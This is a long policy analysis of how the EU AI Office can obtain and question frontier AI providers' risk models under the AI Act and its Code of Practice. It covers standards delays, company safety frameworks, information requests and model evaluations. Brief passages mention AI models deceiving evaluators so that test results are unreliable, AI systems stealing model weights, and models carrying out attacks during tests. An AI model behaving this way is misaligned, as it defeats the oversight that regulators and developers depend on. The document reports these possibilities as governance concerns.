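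CEN and CENELEC have tried to develop standards faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional and temporary" measure that lets JTC 21 skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. The committee then addresses comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. This saves time, but a standard may go into force with a serious flaw that an expert spotted during the enquiry.

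In October 2026 the Commission proposed wider reforms, summarised in The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The reforms would cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four and let companies use interim results to support their case for conformity. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree. Four years is still a long time in AI risk modelling, where the most detailed published models of cyber-attacks are only a year old.

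Critics also object to how heavily industry is represented on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% civil society, according to *Big Tech’s influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. Outsiders can't check either figure because CEN and CENELEC don't publish the experts' affiliations, and the Commission says it doesn't hold them.

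The Commission defends companies' role in standard-setting on the grounds that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. This defence is reasonable but incomplete. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management, so the largest companies don't fully control the process. But company influence could be a bigger problem for standards on systemic risk, because only a few companies build the models concerned, and they have both the most relevant knowledge and the strongest interest in an easy standard.

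The secrecy makes such influence hard to detect. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho raised the lack of public access to JTC 21's agendas, minutes and membership. Her inquiry led to a formal request in November, reported in the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

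The third objection is that a standard might fix a method too early. If JTC 21 had required fault trees in 2024, providers might now be drawing them for risks that fault trees describe badly, and changing the standard would take years. This is a strong argument against naming a technique, but a much weaker one against a duty to record assumptions, because those records would remain useful whichever technique providers end up using.

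### Common specifications and common rules

The Act gives the Commission two ways to proceed without the standards bodies. Both can cover the obligations in Article 55, but the conditions for using them are not currently met.

Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt common specifications, technical rules it writes itself. In the Act's 2024 wording, they can cover the duties on general-purpose models as well as the high-risk requirements. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a standard, while a provider that doesn't has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

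The Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41 only if it has first requested a harmonised standard for the duties in question and the request has failed, for example because no standards body accepted it, or because the standard was late or fell short of the request. There must also be no such standard already cited, or expected to be cited within a reasonable time. The Commission has apparently never requested a standard on systemic risk, so it can't yet use Article 41 for risk modelling. A request would therefore be worth making even if the Commission expected JTC 21 to miss the deadline. In February 2026, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications even for the delayed high-risk standards, and might issue guidance instead.

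Article 56(9) allows the Commission to adopt "common rules" for the duties in Articles 53 and 55. These could be more forceful than common specifications, because the text does not expressly let providers justify an equivalent solution instead. They would presumably also apply to providers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta. But the Commission may use this power only if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The drafters finished in July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board then confirmed that the Code was adequate.

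The Office could perhaps revive the power by reversing its assessment that the Code is adequate, since Article 56(6) calls for regular monitoring of whether codes achieve their objectives. A provider would reply that Article 56(9) refers to the original assessment, made around the August 2025 deadline. The wording supports either reading. To fix one Measure on risk modelling, the Office would also have to declare the whole Code inadequate, or at least its Safety and Security chapter. That drastic step would take away the signatories' main way of showing compliance.

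Amending the Code would be simpler. Under Article 56(8), the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate the review of codes, particularly in light of emerging standards. A revised Measure 3.3 could require providers to record their assumptions and run a sensitivity analysis years before JTC 21 could publish anything on systemic risk. However, it would commit only the companies that accepted the new text.

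## What providers do and what the AI Office has told them

Providers have no technical standard to follow, so one that wants to know whether its risk modelling is good enough will probably look at what its competitors publish and what the AI Office has said. Both contain little about risk modelling in particular.

### What the companies' public frameworks contain

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, searched public documents from over a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety measure in the Code's third draft. The documents included safety frameworks and model cards (public summaries of how a company tested a model). For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. These passages show only that a company had written about a topic, not that it met the measure, and the researchers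 said their work did not indicate legal compliance. The study is out of date on risk modelling, because the third draft did not yet require it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from SaferAI, graded what 12 companies had committed to in their frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI 31%, and the other ten between 4% and 29%.

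None of the 12 providers published a probability or severity score for any of its risk models, so outsiders have no numerical estimates to examine and no inputs to vary. The table shows what the study reported on the remaining points for eight of the best-known providers. Its assumptions column concerns safeguards against loss of control.

| Provider | How the framework models risk | Assumptions | Words or numbers |
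|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Threat modelling", with a scenario for each catastrophic outcome | Implied: deception by a model could make test results unreliable | Outcomes described in words |
| xAI | Critical steps in major scenarios, including five steps to a biological or chemical weapon | Not explicitly acknowledged | Harm from misuse defined as over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI | Threat modelling to judge whether safeguards are sufficient, with little detail | Not explicitly acknowledged | Severe harm defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
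| Anthropic | A commitment to show that it has mapped the likeliest and most serious threats | Not explicitly acknowledged | No numbers for its risk models |
| Google | Some reasoning that links security levels to threats | Acknowledged as necessary, but not listed | "Severe harm" left undefined |
| Microsoft | No concrete scenarios or causal pathways | Not explicitly acknowledged | No numbers for its risk models |
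| Amazon | No concrete scenarios or causal pathways | Not explicitly acknowledged | No numbers for its risk models |
| Mistral AI | No published framework | – | – |

Meta comes closest to naming a method, "threat modelling", but the term covers a family of practices, and another analyst couldn't repeat the work without knowing which one Meta used. One of Meta's cyber scenarios describes an AI that breaks into a well-defended company network, moves through it and steals data or demands a ransom, for much less than criminals charge on the black market. It lists the stages of the attack and gives an example of the capability required, but doesn't include how often each stage would succeed.

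According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's five steps were the only risk model any company had published in its framework. The Code defines risk modelling as a structured process that specifies pathways to harm, and the five steps fit that definition better than the ten pages of prose on cyber-attacks do. The numbers that xAI and OpenAI give define how bad an outcome would have to be, but not how probable each company thinks it is.

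Measure 3.3 requires signatories to take their test results into account when they model risks. The study also found that every company scored 10% or less on committing to use its adversarial testing findings in its risk models. A signatory that still relied on its 2025 text would have to show the AI Office elsewhere that it uses them.

Other reviews reached similar conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update by an international group of experts, found that many frameworks did not explicitly link a model's capabilities to their real-world effects, which a risk model should do. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) added that frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power.

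The SaferAI scores need some caution. They measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good it is. SaferAI also develops numerical risk models and helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its framework. AI Lab Watch, another project that rates AI companies, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%, mainly because SaferAI counted only written commitments in frameworks.

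The table is also a baseline from 2025, so an official who wants to criticise a provider's current method needs that provider's current documents. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI had set out how its safety work fits the Code, but that is the company's own account of its compliance.

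### What only the AI Office can compare

The risk model for a particular AI model belongs in its Model Report, so a company may have sent the Office an excellent risk model even if its public framework doesn't cover risk modelling, or a poor one even if it does.

Outsiders generally can't find out which. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain, particularly trade secrets. Article 55(3) applies this rule to documentation about systemic risk. The Code commits signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, but only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details.

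The Office can therefore compare providers' assumptions across Model Reports, which nobody else can do. For example, it might notice that one provider assumes 3% of ransomware attacks succeed while another, with a similar model, assumes 15%. It can then ask the first provider how it arrived at 3%.

But the Office can't hand over the competitor's report to support its question. If the provider defends its 3%, the Office needs evidence it can disclose, such as published research. It could also publish general findings, for instance that most reports now list their main assumptions. It would have to do this carefully, because so few companies send these reports that readers might guess which company a finding describes.

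*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Providers would disclose these choices but would not have to make them in a particular way. For risk modelling, the equivalent would be a common list of questions, such as which method the provider used and which scenarios it rejected.

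Signatories must be able to show the Office their key decisions on request, so her further argument that nothing compels providers to disclose such choices as decisions is too strong for them. It holds better for disclosure to the public, and for comparisons between companies that record their decisions differently.

### Competitors' practice as a benchmark

None of the 12 companies published a probability for its risk models. A provider can't rely on that alone to justify not having one, because the Code ranks the state of the art above what providers accept as best practice. Competitors' practice can still be evidence of what is feasible, and that evidence may help either the provider or the AI Office.

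The Office benefits when one company does better than the rest. After xAI published its five steps, other providers could hardly claim that publishing a path to harm was impractical. Stelling and colleagues estimate how much companies could improve by adopting each other's best practices. A company that matched the highest score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54% overall, against a median of 18%.

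| Part of the assessment | Median company | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification, which includes risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

A provider that copied the best existing commitments would more than double the typical score in both parts, but would still earn less than half the marks. The industry's best practice in risk modelling may therefore fall well short of what the Code demands. The researchers acknowledge that their criteria are aspirational and that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

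A published commitment is also weak evidence that a method works. xAI has the only published risk model, but the company scored 5% on risk treatment, which covers safeguards. According to the same study, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The Office would have a stronger case if it could show that a company had used a method in a release decision.

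If industry custom set the standard, providers would benefit from sharing the same weaknesses. No company would have to state a probability until its competitors did, and the first to do so would create extra work for all of them. Providers could keep the standard low without agreeing to, because each could wait for another to go first.

Providers' risk modelling may be better than the public evidence suggests, because good methods may appear only in confidential Model Reports. Competitors can't learn from those methods, but a provider's lawyer can cite any public framework, however thin. The Office could partly correct this by encouraging companies to publish their methods without dangerous details or trade secrets.

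### Biological risk evaluations that nobody can compare

The research organisation GovAI worked with experts in AI safety, governance and biosecurity on *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026). The paper found that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks and communicate them to the Office. As a result, providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their evaluations difficult to compare.

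A baseline is whatever the provider compares its model with, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose 30% of novices complete a biology task with a new model, 28% with the provider's previous model, and 20% with only a search engine. The new model raises the success rate by half compared with the search engine, but by only about 7% compared with the previous model. If two companies had identical models but reported results against different baselines, an official could conclude that one model was far more dangerous than the other.

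The mistake can carry over into a risk model. If the risk model's baseline is a world without AI and the provider adds only the 7%, the result leaves out the help that the previous AI model already gave. The provider should therefore list the baseline among its assumptions.

GovAI identified two more problems. Evaluations have focused on ordinary public release and covered other settings less consistently. These settings include trusted access programmes, in which selected users get capabilities that the provider withholds from the public. A provider that assumes its normal safeguards are always on has not modelled those users. There is also little visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to emerging biological risks.

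These findings concern evaluations, which the Code regulates in more detail than risk modelling. Providers' risk models are therefore probably at least as hard to compare as their evaluations, although GovAI looked at only one type of risk.

GovAI's nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks, and a specified response for each capability threshold. GovAI accepts that some of them depend on new guidance from the Office or a revised Code. A standard format for risk models would also help the Office, which could then ask every provider for the same few entries without prescribing how to calculate them.

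### What the Commission told providers in July 2025

Before signatures opened, the European Commission said it would focus its enforcement for signatories on monitoring whether they adhere to the Code. This gives signatories some predictability, but makes Measure 3.3 the obvious place for an official to start. A signatory would find it hard to object to questions about its modelling method, because it chose this kind of supervision when it signed.

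In its guidelines of the same month, the Commission expects companies that have not signed the Code to explain how they comply by other means. It suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information because the Office knows less about their approach.

An honest gap analysis from Meta would include an entry on risk modelling. Meta could write that it uses its own threat scenarios instead of a method from the research literature, and explain why they work equally well. The Office could then question that explanation, and it would have more to examine in Meta's scenarios than in most companies' 2025 frameworks.

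### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, the forum for companies that have signed the Code. In March 2026 the Taskforce's subjects included aggregate forecasts and harmful manipulation. The Code requires each company to estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier, and the company can take into account aggregate forecasts produced with other providers. These forecasts cover when a dangerous capability may arise but not how much harm would follow.

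The July 2026 meeting was more relevant to risk modelling. The AI Office explained how information about the real-world use of models could support systemic risk assessments after release, according to *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy.

Usage data could replace some of a provider's guesses. The ransomware provider in the earlier worked example expected 1,600 attempts and €144 million of damage a year. If it detects 500 attempts in three months after release, equivalent to 2,000 a year, the expected damage rises proportionally to €180 million, still below its limit of €250 million. But if its monitoring catches only two-thirds of attempts, the true number is 3,000 a year and the expected damage is €270 million, which exceeds the limit. The provider no longer has to guess how many attempts to expect, but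 it now has to assume a detection rate, and that assumption determines whether the risk is acceptable.

The Taskforce also discussed marginal-risk clauses, which let a company relax its approach when competitors release models that may be unsafe. In the version Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in such a case, because its own model would add little to the total risk. OpenAI had a similar clause.

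The AI Office stressed that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports the same message but describes the clauses as a reason to advance a model's capabilities, not to change a safety approach. Digital Magazin, a German trade publication, adds that a provider would have to document which competing model it relies on. Neither CADE account mentions that condition, so providers shouldn't treat it as settled.

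A marginal-risk argument needs an unusually careful risk model. Suppose a provider expects its model to cause €300 million of damage a year, above its €250 million limit. It argues that criminals would cause €280 million of that with a competitor's model anyway, so its own release adds only €20 million. This assumes that the competitor's model is nearly as useful to criminals and will remain available to them. If the competitor fixes its safeguards next month, the provider can no longer subtract most of the €280 million. And if the competitor makes the same argument, neither company takes responsibility for that damage.

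The Office's position on safeguards is also relevant to the benchmark question. If a company can't normally lower its safeguards because competitors have weak ones, it would be odd to let it lower its modelling standards for the same reason. This is an argument by analogy, and the Office has not said it about Measure 3.3.

### A published interpretation of another commitment

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a much more detailed interpretation. It appeared on 28 October 2026 and covers Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The listed author is the Commission department that includes the AI Office.

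The report covers how providers should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should prioritise. It examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rules. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a reading should let a rule achieve its purpose. It describes how the commitment reflects best practices in other safety-critical industries, and ends with implementation priorities and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

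The Commission has apparently published nothing comparable on Measure 3.3, but the same approach would work well there. In analysing the wording, the Commission would have to explain how much structure a "structured process" needs, and in comparing the measure with the surrounding text, it would have to deal with the missing appendix. It could cite the nuclear industry's long use of fault trees as a precedent from outside AI. It could then provide a checklist for checking whether the provider had named its method, recorded the assumptions that could reverse its decision, and tested them.

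Other official work has concentrated on evaluations and monitoring. In a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommended reserving the most costly safety evaluations for models above a capability threshold or intended for high-risk uses. In August 2026 the Office made its first formal requests, which on safety covered security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. This suggests that risk modelling is not yet the Office's first priority, but providers would be unwise to assume that the Office will accept any risk modelling they send.

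### How much weight such guidance carries

The European Commission says in its FAQ that the AI Office may issue guidance to clarify concepts relevant to the Code. The recital on interpretation would make it hard for signatories to ignore guidance on what one of the Code's open-ended phrases means, though guidance could hardly override clear wording.

A statement's weight also depends on its form. Guidelines that the Commission has formally adopted carry the most. The report on Commitment 8 carries less if it is only research that the Commission published, however thorough its reasoning. A remark at a Taskforce meeting carries even less weight, especially if a provider knows it only from a short summary. An official could use the remark to explain why they are asking a question, but would need the text of the Code or the Act to show that the provider's answer falls short.

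Guidance doesn't bind the EU courts, which decide for themselves what the Act means, but it can restrict the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005), a case about cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that when the Commission publishes rules on how it will use its discretion, it can't depart from them without risking a breach of principles such as equal treatment. Guidance on Measure 3.3 would therefore protect a provider that followed it. This may be one reason for the Office to move slowly, since if a checklist turned out to be too easy, the Office would find it awkward to require more.

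The FAQ also confirms that a company may withdraw its signature at any time. A company that withdrew over a demanding note on risk modelling would lose the benefits of signing and would still have to assess systemic risks under Article 55. Withdrawing is probably not worthwhile for most companies if the Office asks them only to record their assumptions, but it would be more attractive if the Office tried to prescribe a method.

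## How the AI Office obtains and questions a risk model

Suppose a signatory's Model Report includes ten pages of prose on cyber-attacks. The provider rates the ransomware risk "moderate" but doesn't say how many attacks it expects or how often they would succeed. The AI Office can question the provider, test the AI model, or do both. It can't reject the report, because it doesn't approve models.

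| Stage | What triggers it | What the Office can ask for | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report | A signatory releases a model or updates its report | Nothing yet | Send the report described in the Code |
| Technical compliance dialogue | The Office has questions | Anything | Nothing under the AI Act, though a signatory has promised to show some records on request |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Office wants to assess compliance, or the Scientific Panel makes a substantiated request | Existing documentation and necessary "additional information" | Supply it, correct and complete, by the deadline |
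| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Information from Article 91 is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk | Access to the AI model, including its source code | Give access on the Commission's terms |

The Office doesn't have to go through these stages in order. It can send a formal request without first holding a dialogue, and if it is investigating a systemic risk it can go straight to an evaluation.

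### From the report to a dialogue

The first stage applies only to signatories. Meta is not a signatory, so it does not have to send the Office a Model Report. An official may therefore have to request Meta's risk modelling before they can identify any flaws in it.

The AI Act doesn't mention technical compliance dialogues. It lets the Office open a "structured dialogue" before requesting information or access to a model, but doesn't explicitly require the provider to take part. In either kind of dialogue, the Office can ask for a new sensitivity analysis. A provider may well agree, since varying a few assumptions takes less work than a dispute, but the Office can't fine it for declining.

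The consequences of giving a misleading answer in a dialogue are less clear. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows fines for a provider that "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". This wording directly follows a reference to Article 91, so it probably covers only replies to formal requests. An official who expects to rely on an answer later therefore has a reason to ask for it formally.

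### Documentation and "additional information"

Article 91 covers the documentation that the provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" necessary for assessing whether the provider complies with the Act.

A spreadsheet behind the ten pages might not count as documentation drawn up under the Act. Article 55(1)(b), on assessing systemic risks, doesn't mention documentation, and risk modelling isn't on the Code's list of documents to prepare in advance. But the spreadsheet would almost certainly count as additional information, because an official can't judge an assessment without seeing what it is based on. The Office can obtain existing material either way, but it has to be ready to explain why it needs additional information.

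The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. EU competition law has similar rules, and *HeidelbergCement* (C-247/14 P, 2016) suggests how strictly the courts may apply such requirements. The Commission had ordered a cement company to answer a very long questionnaire more than two years after its first inspections in the case. The Court of Justice annulled the decision because its reasons were too brief and vague for the company to tell why the Commission needed the answers.

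A request for "all information on risk modelling, in order to assess compliance with the AI Act" would be open to the same criticism. The Office would be much safer writing that the report rates the ransomware risk as moderate without giving a success rate, and that it needs the rate to assess compliance with Article 55(1)(b). The comparison with competition cases has limits, because a competition investigation starts from a suspected infringement, while Article 91 only requires that the Office is assessing compliance. The Court also expected more precision from the Commission because the Commission's investigation was so far advanced. An early request under the AI Act can probably be broader.

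*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets out procedures for evaluations and fines, lets the provider ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete.

### Simple requests and binding decisions

In competition law, the Commission can ask a company for information by simple request or by decision. The company may ignore a simple request, and risks a fine only if its answer is incorrect or misleading. If the Commission asks by decision, the company must answer or face fines or daily penalties, but it can challenge the decision in court.

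Article 91 makes no such distinction. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. The implementing regulation could have introduced two tiers, but it mentions a decision only for access to a model and does not specify the form of requests for information. The wording therefore makes every request under Article 91 binding, whatever its heading.

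The confusion may come partly from the AI Omnibus, the July 2026 regulation that also postponed the high-risk rules. Besides models, the AI Office supervises some AI systems, such as a chatbot built by the same company as its underlying model. Mondaq explains that for those systems, the Office can send a simple request, which the provider need not answer, or issue a formal decision. It can also interview people and inspect premises.

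The Omnibus did not change the rules for models. The European Commission's consolidated text, which marks the amendments, shows none in Article 91 or Article 92. Officials therefore still cannot use these articles to enter a provider's offices and look for the spreadsheet behind a risk model.

### Can the Office demand an analysis that doesn't exist?

If the provider has already run a sensitivity analysis, the Office can ask for it. It is much less certain that the Office can make the provider run one, and no EU court has decided this question under the AI Act.

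A provider can't refuse a question just because answering it takes work, even though "documentation" and "information" both suggest material that already exists. In *Qualcomm* (C-466/19 P, 2021), the Commission was investigating whether Qualcomm, a chip maker, had sold below cost, and ordered it to answer detailed questions about its prices and costs. Qualcomm objected, among other things, to the effort of compiling and processing data for its answers. The Court of Justice dismissed its appeal.

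By analogy, the Office could probably ask for a recalculation. Suppose the ten pages are based on the spreadsheet from the earlier worked example. If the Office asks what happens when the success rate is 6% instead of 3%, the provider changes one cell, and the expected damage doubles to €288 million a year.

If no spreadsheet ever existed, the provider would have to estimate four quantities for the first time to answer the same question. Qualcomm could work from its own business records, but no company's records show how many criminal groups will want to use a new AI model. The provider would have to form a new judgement, perhaps with the help of outside experts, which is closer to research than to supplying information.

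The Office can reasonably argue that its powers are broader than *Qualcomm* suggests. Competition law doesn't generally oblige companies to assess their conduct in advance, but Article 55 does oblige AI providers to assess systemic risks, so the Office would only be asking for work that the provider should already have done. The provider could reply that if the duty included a sensitivity analysis, its absence is already enough to show that the provider fell short, so a new one isn't "necessary" for assessing compliance. An analysis produced after the request would also reveal little about how carefully the provider worked before release.

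The provider's argument seems stronger. Article 91 probably covers recalculation with existing data, but not new research. The Office can still get close to what it wants in other ways:

- It can ask for the inputs and the formula, then vary them itself. For a model with four inputs, this takes an afternoon.
- It can ask whether the provider ran a sensitivity analysis and get a "no" on record. It could then use that answer as evidence when it orders the missing work under Article 93, its separate power to require corrective measures.

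A non-signatory has a further reason to do the analysis without being ordered to. Article 55(2) requires it to demonstrate that its own approach is adequate, which would be hard if it couldn't say whether its conclusion would still hold with a different success rate.

The provider might also object that answering "no" would incriminate it, but that objection would probably fail under *Orkem* (374/87, 1989), a case about a suspected chemical cartel. The Court of Justice held that a company must answer factual questions and hand over documents even if they help to prove an infringement, but that the Commission can't force it to admit the infringement. "Did you vary the success rate?" is a question of fact, so the provider would probably have to answer it. It could refuse to answer "Why did you fail to use a state-of-the-art method?", because that question assumes the breach that the Office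 would have to prove.

### Four questions about one risk model

An official could put these questions to the provider that rated its ransomware risk as moderate. The middle column shows how safe each question would be to include in a formal request.

| Question | Legal ground | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which method did you use to build the ransomware risk model, and why did you choose it? | Firm | A signatory has promised to justify its choice on request. For a non-signatory, the method is necessary information about how it assessed the risk. |
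| How many groups, attempts and successful attacks did you assume, and on what evidence? Please attach any calculation as it stood on the release date. | Firm | The question concerns existing facts and documents. If the provider assumed no numbers, it can answer that. |
| Did you test whether the rating would change if more attacks succeeded? If so, what were the results? | Firm | It asks what the provider did, and does not ask it to do anything new. |
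| What would the expected damage be at success rates of 2%, 4% and 6%, and would you still accept the risk in each case? | Disputed | With a spreadsheet, the first half is a recalculation. Without one it is new analysis. The second half asks for a hypothetical decision. |

The second question is about the calculation "as it stood on the release date" because the provider might otherwise give the Office a much better risk model than the one it used in deciding to release.

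A signatory would find it harder than a non-signatory to resist answering the second half of the last question, because Measure 7.2(2) of the Code already requires signatories to state when their justification would fail. A signatory could still argue that the requirement covers only future events.

### What testing the AI model can add

Article 92 gives the Office access to the AI model but does not entitle the Office to a better risk model. The Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating the AI model. It can evaluate the model to check compliance, if the provider's replies under Article 91 were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk.

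Under the implementing regulation, the European Commission can ask for access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its source code and the infrastructure it runs on. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing, as far as needed to protect the evaluation.

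Testing by the Office would help most with checking assumptions about what the AI model can do. For example, a provider's risk rating may depend on the assumption that no group can get past the safeguards without inside help. If the Office's testers get past them from outside in two days, that assumption is false. Once the Office has told a signatory the result, Measure 3.3 obliges the signatory to take it into account.

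However, no test of an AI model can measure how many criminal groups there are or how often companies' backups fail. The official still needs the provider's assumptions about these, and outside evidence to compare them with. Before asking for access, the Office may open a structured dialogue about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and procedures for mitigating risk. It can raise the risk model in that dialogue, but the provider again has no stated duty to produce new work.

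The Office is preparing for evaluations. The Commission is building its own secure test environments for the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announces a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access to its staff, documents and models. Such an evaluator could see how the company arrived at its 3% success rate, which no one could learn by testing the model from outside. The workshop will discuss basic questions that are still open, including how much access is appropriate and what the evaluators may publish.

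### The first requests, August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining the power, although sources disagree on the date. Mätzler, the lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late for the first requests because they were already reported on 26 August. That day, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said the Commission used its new powers that week. Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reported that a spokesman had confirmed the requests.

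The later date may come from a LinkedIn post. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Virkkunen posted about enforcement on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The Commission doesn't seem to have published the requests or an official date, so the 24 August date relies on Mätzler's account, though it fits what Virkkunen and the spokesman said.

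Sources also differ on whether the requests were binding. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", which in competition law would mean that companies could ignore them. Mondaq calls them legally binding. Euractiv reports that the Commission follows an unanswered request with a second one and fines a company only if it ignores that too. The text of Article 91 takes precedence over a request's title, so the requests were most likely binding from the start. The second request would then be an extra chance to comply, which the Commission does not have to offer.

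More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, but it is unclear how many of the requests concerned safety. Euractiv and Mondaq link that number to the requests on copyright. Virkkunen confirmed only that the recipients included some developers of the most advanced models, and told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. In October, a cash.ch headline, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, in connection with attacks that their models had carried out during tests. The headline is weak evidence, and it may refer to later requests.

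On safety, Virkkunen mentioned how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. She did not mention risk modelling, but it may have come up, since Mätzler reports additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, and that article requires them to assess those risks.

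The Commission has since taken a sharper tone. According to etailment, its spokesman said in September that it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. But by December 2026 the Commission had apparently not announced any evaluation under Article 92 or any fine against a model provider.

### Who would read the answers

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 38 worked in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for the Office's new enforcement tasks, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

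As a rough estimate, the Office would receive 80 risk assessments a year (10 × 2 × 4) if ten providers each had one top model, updated its report every six months and covered the four compulsory risks. Each assessment may contain several risk models. The safety team could read them all, but it could hardly examine many of them as closely as SaferAI examined its own estimates, because it also has to deal with incidents, security and evaluations. Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

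The Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent experts, can send the Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert has to give facts and reasons, and can lead to an evaluation under Article 92. The Panel can also ask the Commission to request information the Panel needs for its tasks. So if its cyber experts doubted that only 3% of ransomware attacks succeed, they could ask for the evidence before deciding whether to raise an alert. A weak risk model wouldn't justify an alert by itself, because the alert has to concern a risk from the AI model.

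The Commission can also appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. It can choose them directly from the Panel, from a standing list after an open call, or through public procurement. The Commission says it has put out a tender for technical assistance on AI safety, with one part devoted to AI agents.

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, including providers other than the one under evaluation. A recent contract for work like SaferAI's on G42's framework wouldn't automatically exclude an expert, but the provider under evaluation could object to the appointment.

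The Office also gets information through a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on other providers' models. An employee could report that a provider wrote its risk model after deciding to release the AI model, which an official would be unlikely to discover from the document.

### Dialogue or early use of the powers

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups, including SaferAI, wrote to the Commission's leaders urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and not to neglect biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

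The Commission still prefers to talk to providers first, and an official told Soares that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with them. The August requests show that it doesn't always wait long before sending formal requests. But Virkkunen said some companies received no request because they were already talking to the Commission, so a cooperative provider may avoid formal questions for some time.

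The Office has good reason to start with dialogue on risk modelling. The Code's wording is open to dispute, the methods are new, and a provider that isn't preparing for litigation is more likely to admit that its 3% estimate was a guess. Dialogue is also the only stage at which the Office can ask for new analysis without first settling whether it is entitled to it. But the provider can give vague answers for months while the model is on sale.

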